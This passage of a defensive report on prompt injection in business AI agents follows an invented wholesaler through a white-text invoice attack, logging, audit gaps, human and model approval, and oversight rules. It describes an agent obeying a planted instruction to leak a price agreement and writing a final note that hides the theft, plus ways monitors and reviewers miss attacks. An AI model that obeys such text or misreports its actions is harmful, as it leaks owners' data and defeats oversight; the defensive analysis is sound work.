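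The most expensive remaining attack on the wholesaler is probably a false invoice that quotes a real order, because the program is allowed to take every step needed to pay it. If the payment goes to the bank account on record, a stranger gains nothing, but a dishonest supplier could still profit unless the program also checks deliveries.

### Detection or design?

Those who favour limiting damage through system design argue that a detector that sometimes misses can't stop an attacker who keeps trying. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, saw "alarmingly little progress towards a robust solution" in two and a half years and welcomed CaMeL as an exception. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* openly accepts that protection makes agents less capable. Its 11 authors, from organisations including IBM,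 ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft, deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, Willison (2025) reports in a post on the paper. Meta calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". The post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supports the premise, as it finds no security boundary inside a prompt.

Ma and colleagues provide evidence for this view. They used an automated attacker that kept rewording its instructions to get past each defence. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 26.7 percent against a text classifier called PIGuard, but fell slightly against ROPE, from 3.7 to 2.8 percent.

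Others reply that strict designs use too many tokens and leave too many tasks unfinished. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that using a model to clean tool results before the agent reads them is at least as secure as CaMeL. For a typical task, CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent, while the cleaning model used about half as many. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 2.5 percent of attacks succeeded against CaMeL and 7.5 percent against PromptArmor, which removes suspicious passages. But agents completed 90 percent of tasks with PromptArmor and only 27.5 percent with CaMeL. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, so the test may have had as few as 40 cases, in which case the difference in security would be one successful attack against three.

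A second objection is that someone has to write the policies. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a defence in which the agent's own model writes them, and attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. The same policies blocked 25 to 77 percent of the changes that agents tried to make under attack. A person can write better policies for a narrow job, but not for every request that might reach a help desk. The Argus paper adds that CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the software that runs the agent. An owner who rents an agent platform may be unable to do that.

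Some designs fall between these extremes. *SecureClaw* (2026) keeps the agent's ordinary loop. It let through 4 of 629 attacks, while CaMeL let through none, but the agent completed 59 of 97 harmless tasks with SecureClaw and only 29 with CaMeL.

Meta and Google use both approaches. Meta publishes the Rule of Two and the Prompt Guard classifier, and recommends several layers of defence. Google sells a screening service, and its researchers developed CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also presents CaMeL as a complement to other defences.

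The case for relying on design is strongest when the owner can state the task in advance. CaMeL loses points on the benchmarks when it fails to plan unfamiliar tasks, a problem the wholesaler largely avoids by using one program for all invoices. A help desk that handles unpredictable requests can't avoid it, and has to rely more on detection for whatever its fixed rules don't cover. A detector is still useful to the wholesaler, because a forwarded invoice can carry a phishing link to a manager. If the detector misses the link, the manager may still recognise it, whereas nobody would have seen the price agreement being sent out.

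## What must be logged so that an owner can see what the agent processed?

Suppose the wholesaler runs its accounts-payable agent without a fixed program, and on 6 October 2026 the agent obeys the white text in the pallet invoice. On 20 November the competing supplier phones to ask how its prices were leaked. The wholesaler has to find out which message caused the leak, what the model received, what the agent did, what information left the company, and which other runs processed the same text. It can answer these questions only from records its software made at the time.

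### A trace of the pallet invoice

A trace is the linked record of one run, from the triggering message through the model's steps and tool calls to the result. Here is a complete trace for 6 October, with invented values. The first table lists the facts that apply to the whole run.

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Run | 4471, started 09:14:03 |
| Triggering message | M-20817, from the pallet supplier's address |
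| Original message | Complete file, hash 9f3c… |
| Normalised text | Full text, hash 51be…, no characters removed |
| Owner's instructions | Version 14, full text |
| Model | Provider, model name and exact version |
| Account and permissions | "ap-agent": read orders and supplier files, create payment tasks, send mail |
| Detector | Text classifier, version 3, score 0.22, threshold 0.50 |
| Decision | Let the agent run |

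The second table lists the model calls. Each call also receives everything from the rows above it, and the words in brackets give the source of the new text.

| Step | Time | New text in the model's input | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:05 | Instructions (owner), M-20817 (outsider) | Find order 3381 | Order for 400 pallets, manager's address |
| 2 | 09:14:09 | Result 1 (order system) | Create payment task, order 3381, $6,200 | Task 88120 |
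| 3 | 09:14:13 | Result 2 (accounting system) | Forward M-20817 to the manager | Sent as mail O-5530 |
| 4 | 09:14:18 | Result 3 (mail server) | Search supplier files for the competitor's price agreement | File F-209, full text |
| 5 | 09:14:24 | Result 4 (supplier files) | Send F-209 to an outside address | Sent as mail O-5531 |
| 6 | 09:14:29 | Result 5 (mail server) | None | Final note: "Invoice recorded and forwarded to the manager." |

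A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character almost certainly gives a different one. The wholesaler can use the hash to show that the stored invoice is the one that arrived, and to look for copies of it.

The trace must include the exact text the model received because this can differ from the email. The pipeline may have turned HTML into plain text, extracted an attachment, cut off a long thread or joined the message to the owner's instructions. The trace must also include version numbers, since by November the wholesaler may have rewritten the instructions and the provider may have updated the model.

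Nylas advises developers to log every decision to allow or deny an action. A missed attack results only in decisions to allow, so a log of blocked messages would have no record of run 4471.

### From the leak back to the invoice

The wholesaler learns from the competing supplier's call which document is involved, so it searches its traces for F-209 and finds steps 4 and 5. Step 5 gives the recipient and the outgoing mail's number, O-5531. The mail server's own record of O-5531 confirms that the message was sent. The wholesaler then uses the run's first table to find M-20817. The outside address appears below the signature in that message and nowhere in the text from other sources.

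This is strong evidence that the passage below the signature caused the theft. An investigator can test this by repeating the model call at step 4 with and without the passage, much as AgentSentry does during a run, but without executing any tool calls. If the search for the price agreement appears in most repeats with the passage and in none without it, the passage caused the search. Each version needs more than one repeat because the model's output varies. The test also works only if the provider still offers the same model version.

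A hash of the whole message is not enough to find other affected runs, because an attacker who puts the same sentence under twenty different invoices produces twenty different hashes. The pipeline can hash each sentence of the normalised text instead, or the wholesaler can search the full text. The search has to include tool results as well as incoming messages, because the sentence may have reached another agent through the forwarded invoice. Runs in which the agent ignored the sentence are also useful, because they show when the attacker was trying and from which addresses.

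A trace may not include all the data that left, because other software can send data out later, as in one of the ReLeak chains. The wholesaler therefore also needs its mail, web and DNS records for the period around the run.

Those records can't replace the trace. The mail log shows that the wholesaler's account sent F-209 to a stranger and that several hundred messages arrived the same day, but it doesn't link that email to any of them. In Copilot Studio, where triggers use the builder's credentials, such a log could well point to the employee who built the agent.

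The agent's own summary is worse because it can hide an attack. The final note in step 6 is true but omits the theft. Attackers often hid their attacks this way in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The software around the model should write the trace, since anything the model writes about its own run may follow the attacker's wording.

### A viewer for text that people can't see

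An investigator who opens M-20817 in an ordinary mail program sees a routine invoice. A trace viewer should show the text the model received in one plain colour and size, which exposes the white sentence. It should replace each invisible character with a label, such as [U+E0041] for the invisible capital A, and spell out any hidden sentence in normal letters beside the labels. If the pipeline has an image of the page, the viewer can also mark text that doesn't appear in the image.

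The log viewer shouldn't load images or turn addresses into links, because displaying a logged answer could then send the stolen data out again, as in ReLeak's image chain. An attacker can also write a line that looks like a log entry, such as a false detector score. If the software keeps the message in its own field and shows line breaks as symbols, the investigator can't mistake the attacker's line for a real entry.

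### OpenTelemetry's defaults

OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises how software records what it does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named values. A span can also hold the identifier of the span that led to it, so the spans of one run form a trace.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define separate span types for model calls and tool calls. Most of the information the wholesaler needs to log is optional under these conventions.

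| Information | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended |
| Owner's instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Only if the owner opts in |
| Text sent to the model | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Only if the owner opts in |
| Text the model returned | `gen_ai.output.messages` | Only if the owner opts in |
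| Name of the tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Tool's arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Only if the owner opts in |
| Tool's result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Only if the owner opts in |

With the default settings, the record of run 4471 would show six model calls and five tool calls. An investigator could see that the agent used a mail tool twice instead of once, which is a useful hint, but could not see what it sent or to whom.

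OpenTelemetry advises against recording the text an agent processes by default, citing cost, regulation and the need for separate access rules. An owner who wants the text can record it in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends storing it elsewhere for production systems with a lot of data or sensitive content.

Many systems keep only a sample of their spans to save money. If the wholesaler kept a random 10 percent of its runs, it would have a 90 percent chance of losing run 4471. Under the conventions, software that uploads text to separate storage should do so whether or not the sample includes the span. The conventions also allow tools to shorten long messages, and a tool that kept only the beginning of each email would cut off the white text below the signature.

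Each message carries a role, such as user, assistant or tool. If a pipeline combines a supplier's email and the owner's instructions in one message, both get the same role, so the owner has to record separately where each part came from. OpenTelemetry's fields for an evaluation's score and label could hold a detector's verdict.

OpenTelemetry's conventions are still in development. Greptime (2026) explains that version 1.37 replaced a separate event for each message with three combined fields, because long conversations produced too many events and the events were hard to query. To avoid breaking existing systems, OpenTelemetry asks older tools to keep producing the earlier format unless the owner switches. Two tools may therefore record the same run under different names, so it is better to check for this before an incident.

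### Microsoft's audit records

Microsoft's platforms spread the evidence of what an agent processed across several records. The general audit log contains much of it. Microsoft lists fields for the user, the time, the names and versions of the agent and model, and every file or email accessed. Each accessed item has its own identifier and a yes-or-no flag for a detected prompt injection, so an investigator can link an alarm to a particular email. The flag doesn't include a score or threshold.

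TechInformed reports that Microsoft's June 2026 guide for investigators says the log doesn't contain the text of prompts and responses, and directs them to other tools for it. Microsoft says the guide's method starts with who used the system, when and through which service, then looks at the resources involved, and only then at alarms.

For Copilot Studio agents, Microsoft says that an audit event holds a transcript's identifier, while a separate product "attempts to retrieve" the text. Some channels produce no log, and an administrator can set the text to be kept for zero days. Microsoft says the platform keeps transcripts for 30 days by default, so the wholesaler's transcript from 6 October would have been deleted on 5 November, about two weeks before the phone call.

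A newer Microsoft service comes closer to the sample trace. *Observability integration for Copilot Studio* describes automatically produced, linked OpenTelemetry spans for the agent's start, its tool calls and its output. The tool spans include arguments and results, so they could show the search for F-209. But the service covers only authenticated sessions, redacts sensitive data, shortens long arguments and results, and doesn't log agents whose names exceed 42 characters. Microsoft's sample events all come from a person chatting with an agent, so an owner should check that a run started by an incoming email leaves the same records.

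A business database can keep its own log of the changes an agent makes. Microsoft (2025) describes an audit feature in its business database, Dataverse, that records which agent changed which columns and when, and separates changes by AI from changes by people. If the wholesaler kept its payment tasks in Dataverse, this feature would record step 2 of the run but not the outgoing email.

An owner whose agent runs on Google's or Salesforce's platform should also check whether that platform's log stores the text the agent processed, how long it keeps the text, and whether it includes triggered runs.

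### Actions missing from the log

An audit log can also omit actions that the vendor documents as logged. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a company that sells security training, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording the file in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that Korman caused this deliberately by asking Copilot not to link to the file, and the log entry then no longer named it.

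Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled the full fix for 17 August. It issued no CVE number and told Korman it did not plan to inform customers. Michael Bargury of Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. The gap could also occur by chance, so Pistachio concludes that the logs of any organisation that used Copilot before the fix may be incomplete.

*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports one independent test, using a single prompt, that supports the fix. When Copilot was asked to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, the audit record now named the files. Korman triggered the gap through a user's own request, but a planted instruction could plausibly have used the same words to hide which file it made Copilot open.

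Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio also failed to log four kinds of administrative changes to agents in August and September 2025. Someone with editing rights could remove an agent's login requirement, switch off its detailed conversation log, share the agent or publish the altered version without leaving a record. Outsiders could then have used the agent without their interactions being logged, because Microsoft's log requires an authenticated user.

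Microsoft fixed all four by October. In November Datadog Security Labs found that two had again stopped appearing reliably, and in March 2026 Microsoft replied that it couldn't reproduce the problem.

Someone found each gap by performing a known action and looking for its record. An owner can do the same by regularly sending the agent a harmless test message and checking that every expected field appears. Datadog waited 24 hours before concluding that an entry was missing, because entries can arrive late.

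### Showing that nobody has changed the log

An attacker who gains control of an agent, or of an administrator's account, may try to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. If r<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th record, H the hash function and ‖ means that one text follows the other, the software stores with each record the value

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ r<sub>i</sub>).

Each hash therefore depends on all the records before it. Suppose someone later changes step 4 of the trace to show a search for a delivery note. The table uses invented four-character hashes; real ones are much longer.

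| Record | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3, forward the invoice | a41c | a41c |
| Step 4, search the supplier files | 07e9 | c3b8 |
| Step 5, send F-209 | d250 | 61f4 |

The mismatch begins at step 4 and continues to the end of the log. Deleting step 4 would also break the chain.

This works only if the forger can't replace the stored hashes as well. Someone with full control of the log can recompute them all and leave a consistent chain, or delete the last few records and leave a shorter one. The wholesaler can guard against this by copying the latest hash every hour to a system that neither the agent's account nor the log's administrators can change. A forger then has less than an hour to alter a record unnoticed.

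The chain shows that a record has changed, but restoring the original requires a second copy. It also can't detect an action that was never recorded, so the Copilot log entries that omitted a file would still have formed a valid chain.

### Privacy, retention and cost

The full trace of run 4471 contains the supplier's contact and bank details and the price agreement, which was the result of step 4. Anyone who can read the trace can therefore read the stolen document. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* defends Microsoft's decision to keep text out of the general audit log on the grounds that an attacker who took over an administrator's account could otherwise collect large amounts of sensitive company data from the log alone.

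If the wholesaler stores the text separately, as OpenTelemetry recommends, it can let most staff see the times, tool names and scores, and only a few investigators see the content. If the hash chain covers a hash of each text instead of the text itself, the wholesaler can delete old content without breaking the chain. A hash of something short, such as a bank account number, still needs protection, because anyone who sees it can hash every possible number and look for a match.

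A detailed log can also be a burden in a lawsuit. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a log shows Copilot opened a file, the other side may demand that file, even if Copilot opened it only briefly during a search.

How long to keep logs depends on how late a theft might be discovered. The wholesaler learned of its theft after 45 days. EchoLeak took up to five months to fix, and an owner who first learned of it from the public announcement would have needed text at least that old to look for earlier attacks. Keeping the text for six months and the other fields for longer would cover both cases, unless data protection law sets a shorter limit.

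Storage needn't cost much. For illustration, if an original email with its attachment takes 1 megabyte and the rest of the trace takes 0.1, then 10,000 messages a month produce 11 gigabytes, or 66 gigabytes over six months, which is less than many phones hold. A help desk that receives videos would need far more. Every model call repeats the earlier input, so a simple log of run 4471 would contain the invoice's text six times. To avoid these copies, the software should store each passage once and refer to it by its hash.

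### When an AI tool reads the log

Security staff increasingly ask AI tools to read such records. Microsoft gives the example of an analyst asking its Security Copilot to investigate an alert and summarise what happened. If the tool reads the full trace, it also reads the white text, and it does so with an incident investigator's permissions. An attacker can also plant text aimed at whoever reads the log, such as a claim that the run was an authorised test.

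Ordinary software can do much of the log analysis without a model, such as searching for a hash, listing recipients missing from the directory, or counting runs with two outgoing emails. When a model is needed to read the text, it should have only read-only tools, as Sublime's email scanner does. The investigator should also be able to open the records behind each statement in the model's summary, because a misled model may still leave something out.

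### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. *Article 12*, as published by AI Act Explorer, requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act doesn't specify which data other high-risk systems should record, and that the choice should follow from a risk assessment.

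The EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop a high-risk AI system, to keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months, according to AI Act Explorer. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, for the logs they control. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. If Copilot Studio's transcripts count as such logs, their default retention period of 30 days would be too short.

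None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

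National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the Annex III uses. An agent that pays pallet invoices almost certainly falls outside the high-risk class, as do many agents that sort mail or answer support tickets. An agent that reads emailed job applications and ranks the candidates is probably high-risk.

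Dividing that work among several agents wouldn't help, because the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as quoted by Enzai, treat agents as one system when their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that for high-risk work shared between people and AI, even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and oversight that nobody carried out. On that view, the recruiter's log would also have to show who was responsible for checking the ranking and whether they checked it.

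## How can an owner supervise an agent without approving every action?

The most obvious way to supervise an agent is to have a person approve each action before it happens. The wholesaler's agent processes 10,000 messages a month, and for each one it normally creates a payment task and forwards the invoice. A clerk would have to approve about 950 actions every working day. This would take about two hours a day at eight seconds per action, but would need two full-time clerks at a minute per action, which is enough time to open the invoice and compare it with the order.

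### What people do with approval requests

The largest body of evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, which suggests that they think more carefully about a plan for a whole task than about another single command.

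Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the command in a normal permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They stopped about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic used the result to promote an automatic alternative. Even so, careful users could stop several times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

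Many people also turn off approval requests. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and in 31 the request showed the command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure, so a tool shouldn't treat it as permission to skip future requests.

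Even an attentive reviewer can lack the facts needed to judge an action, because those facts may not be in the action itself, according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). For example, a request to forward an invoice to a manager looks routine, but it doesn't show the clerk whether the manager's address came from the company directory or from the invoice.

### From code to email

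A clerk who supervises an accounts-payable agent might review its actions better than programmers review technical commands, because the clerk sees recipients and amounts in plain language and isn't waiting for their own task to finish, as programmers are.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40 percent of the time and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

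For a second group of participants, a model approved the routine actions and passed the rest to them, including all seven that went too far. The participants still approved 46 percent of those seven.

With only 18 actions, fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Many of the extra actions looked useful, and 88 percent of the first group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. An attacker can also try to make an action look useful, as with the auditor who needs a price agreement. But Yan's agent overreached without any attacker, and no real money or accounts were involved, so the coding figures shouldn't be applied to email as they stand. Both studies suggest that approval by a person is a weak check on an action that looks plausible, and the coding study suggests that it gets weaker with repetition.

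### Fewer approvals that require a check

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that the safest policy is to send that reviewer only some of the agent's actions. The result comes from a model rather than a study of people, but it fits the decline among Anthropic's testers.

The owner then has to decide which actions are risky. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which Australia's cyber security centre wrote with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when a person must approve an action.

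Rules save the owner work only if they allow or forbid an action outright. People in a third group in Yan's study set their own rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions that reached them, more than either other group. The wholesaler should use "never" for looking up other suppliers' agreements, "allow" for forwarding an invoice to a manager in the directory, and "ask" for cases such as a change of bank details. If one message in a thousand involves such a change, the clerk gets ten approval requests a month.

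The wholesaler can require more than a click to approve those ten requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a feature of Amazon's Bedrock Agents that hands control back to a person, who can change an action's details before it runs. The wholesaler could use this to leave the new account number blank, so that the clerk has to call the supplier on the number already on record and type in what the supplier says. This takes perhaps ten minutes per request and catches an attacker who emails false bank details, even from the supplier's own mailbox. It doesn't prevent harm from an action that the owner classed as safe.

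### Time to cancel, and a daily digest

Software can delay an action by holding it in a queue and carrying it out after a set time unless someone cancels it. A person then has to act only when something is wrong, whereas Salesforce's default requires a person to confirm emails before they are sent. The delay should count only working hours, because a two-hour delay that starts at six on a Friday evening would otherwise end long before anyone returns. Delaying a message matters little for a first email to a new address but a great deal for an urgent support reply. In the October theft, a delay would have held the price agreement in the queue, but no one would have had a reason to look there without an alert.

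A daily digest reports what the agent did and links each action to the message that caused it. Listing several hundred invoices a day would again give the owner too much to review, so the digest can summarize in one line all the runs that created one payment task and forwarded one invoice, and list the exceptions separately. The morning after the theft, it would have shown that message M-20817 led to two outgoing emails, one with file F-209 attached. The wholesaler would have discovered the leak after one day instead of 45.

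Each manager could also receive a short list of the invoices the agent had matched to that manager's orders. Managers know whether the pallets arrived, so they can catch a false invoice that quotes a real order, provided the list arrives before the payment goes out. A fixed program would process such an invoice normally.

As with the trace, ordinary software, not the model, should write the digest. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind work on anticipated attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers' trust in automation.

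### Random audits

In an audit, a reviewer reads the whole trace of a run that software picked at random. If the month contains *k* bad runs and the software selects each run with probability *p*, the chance of reviewing at least one bad run is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

The formula assumes that the software selects each run independently. Its result equals the chance of finding a bad run only if the reviewer recognises every bad run selected.

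| Bad runs in the month | 2% reviewed (about 200 runs) | 10% reviewed (about 1,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% |
| 50 | 64% | 99.5% |

At two minutes a run, the smaller audit takes nearly seven hours a month and the larger one about 33. Either would probably miss a single theft. Audits are better at finding problems that persist, such as an attacker who redirects a few invoices every day or a detector that has stopped working.

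If the reviewer recognises only a share *d* of bad runs, *pd* replaces *p*. If *d* is the 13.6 percent from Anthropic's experiment, the 64 percent in the table falls to 13 percent. An auditor who has the full trace and no work to interrupt should do much better than the testers in that experiment, but the owner needs to measure this.

The wholesaler shouldn't rely on random sampling to catch suspicious runs. A normal run has three tool calls, but the run that sent out the stolen price agreement had five. Software can send every run with an unusual number of calls to the reviewer and sample only the rest.

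### Alerts on recipients and volume

An alert requires nothing of the owner until it fires, so it suits events that are rare in ordinary work. An agent that writes only to managers, for example, should rarely try to email an address outside the directory. An alert on such attempts would have caught the theft of the price agreement within seconds. It would also fire when the agent emailed a new manager who wasn't in the directory yet.

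Volume alerts catch a different attacker, one who needs many attempts. One extra email among several hundred wouldn't stand out in a daily total, but the hundreds of attempts it took on average to beat the judge in Microsoft's email contest would. The wholesaler could set an alert for more than three flagged messages from one sender in a day. An attacker can spread the attempts over many addresses, so it also helps to count repeated sentences across senders.

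A trusted account is weak evidence that an action is legitimate. The ASD's ACSC guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems and email. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alert because every action is taken under the agent's trusted identity. Alerts should therefore be based on how the agent's actions compare with what the task required.

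### Test messages with planted instructions

An owner who never sees an alert can't tell whether there are no attacks or the alert is broken. The owner can find out by sending the agent a harmless test attack. For example, the wholesaler could send its agent an invoice from a fictitious supplier, with a request in white text to forward a dummy file to a mailbox the wholesaler controls. The test shows whether the detector flagged the message, whether the agent obeyed, whether the alert reached the right person, and how long that person took to respond. Anthropic's experiment tested its reviewers in much the same way.

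The test supplier needs its own order and bank record so that a successful test attack can't move real money. The pipeline must not recognise the sender as a test, and the wording should change each time because a detector can learn a fixed message. Even with these precautions, a few tests leave the miss rate uncertain. If the system catches 12 out of 12, its true miss rate on similar messages could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 52 out of 52, that limit falls to about 6 percent. The tests don't block attacks, but they reveal failures that would let an attack through.

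### A stop control that also revokes credentials

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and recommends controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and connection to the model. It also counts keys, access grants and logged-in sessions as part of the damage an agent could do.

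For the wholesaler, one button should therefore:

1. Revoke the agent account's passwords, keys and open sessions.
2. Switch off the trigger and end any current runs.
3. Freeze queued emails and payments.

Revoking credentials comes first because it cuts off every program that uses them, including any that an attacker runs with a stolen key. If the agent works under the finance director's account, revoking its credentials also locks out the director, which is another reason to give the agent its own account.

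Stopping the agent limits an attack that is still going on, such as the theft of customer records over many emails, but it can't undo a price the agent has already agreed to. Stopping an invoice agent creates only a day's backlog, so the clerk should be free to do it without asking anyone. Before the agent restarts, someone has to remove the planted message from the inbox, or the agent may read it again.

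### Approval by a second model

A second model can approve actions in place of a human reviewer, without getting tired. Claude Code's automatic mode works this way. Anthropic gives the reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and everything its tools returned. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the decision and keeps malicious instructions on a web page from reaching the reviewing model directly. But without the tool results, the model can't determine where a value such as a manager's address came from.

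The checker treats the user's messages as the source of permission. As with CaMeL, an unattended pipeline therefore has to include only the owner's standing instructions in those messages and keep the supplier's email out.

In Anthropic's experiment, the second model blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. It did worse on real mistakes, allowing 17 percent, or about nine, of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work, the miss rate was 12 percent. It fell to 7 percent after Anthropic gave the second model more information about its surroundings.

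Two checks are much weaker than they look if the same thing fools both. Let *a* be the share of attacks that the agent obeys, and *m* the share of the resulting actions that the checker allows. The attack success rate is

a × m.

Suppose the agent obeys 2 percent of attacks and the checker misses 6 percent of dangerous actions in general. If their errors are unrelated, 0.12 percent of attacks succeed. But an attack plausible enough to make the agent obey may also make the checker approve the resulting action. If the checker approves half of these actions, 1 percent of attacks succeed, about eight times as many.

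In Anthropic's own figures, people were less likely to stop a dangerous command if the model had also missed it. The model allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of those, or 5 percent, compared with 13.6 percent of all the dangerous commands. Requiring human approval as well as the model's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives a rough idea of *m* for planted instructions. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83 percent with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on. The success rate with the reviewer was therefore just under a third of the rate without it, though OpenAI has since updated the feature. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with Anthropic's checker, but only 0.09 percent succeeded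 without any safeguards, so the test gives little evidence of what the checker added.

The wholesaler can reduce the overlap by using a model from another developer. Adding checks that use no model, such as a comparison with the directory, is more reliable because an attacker's explanation can't change the result. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

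### What the law and official guidance require

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human oversight rule in the EU AI Act, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to monitor the system, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The rule doesn't require people to approve each action, except that two people must confirm the result of certain remote biometric identification.

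The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but lets the organisations decide how to arrange the work. These duties start on the same dates as the logging rules and almost certainly don't cover the pallet-invoice agent. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The approval studies support that criticism, since telling people to be aware of a problem doesn't reduce the 950 requests they face each day.

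The joint guidance that the American and British agencies signed in May 2026 applies more widely but is voluntary. The agencies recommend human approval before high-impact actions, along with live monitoring, audits, alerts and ways to reverse what an agent has done. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Using an agent that can send money is consistent with that advice only if something outside the agent controls the payment.

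Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC followed with interim advice on 20 August, which formal guidance will later replace. The NCSC distinguishes agents whose actions people approve beforehand, agents that people watch and can interrupt, and agents that run without human review. For higher-risk uses, it recommends human oversight, real-time monitoring and named people or groups responsible for the agent. It also suggests running agents in office hours before letting them work at night or at weekends.

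*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST and two security agencies, is mainly for developers of highly capable agents. Its definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it doesn't cover prompt injection. But its advice to check containment before resuming work is just as useful for prompt injection.

None of these documents specifies what share of runs to audit, how long a delay should last, or how long someone has to answer an alert. The owner sets these values and decides which actions count as high-impact.

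### A supervision plan for the accounts-payable agent

The wholesaler gives every alert to one person, with a deputy for absences. Lind is the accounts clerk, Clarke the IT manager and Haas the finance director (all invented names).

| Signal | Responsible | Time limit | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to change bank details | Lind | Before the supplier's next payment | Call the number on record |
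| Attempt to email an unknown address or open another supplier's agreement | Clarke | 30 working minutes | Read the source message and stop the agent if it contains a planted instruction |
| More than three flags from one sender in a day | Lind | Same day | Phone the sender |
| Invoice that a manager doesn't recognise | Lind | Before payment | Check the delivery record |
| Test message that raised no alert | Haas | Next working day | Suspend outgoing mail until Clarke finds the fault |

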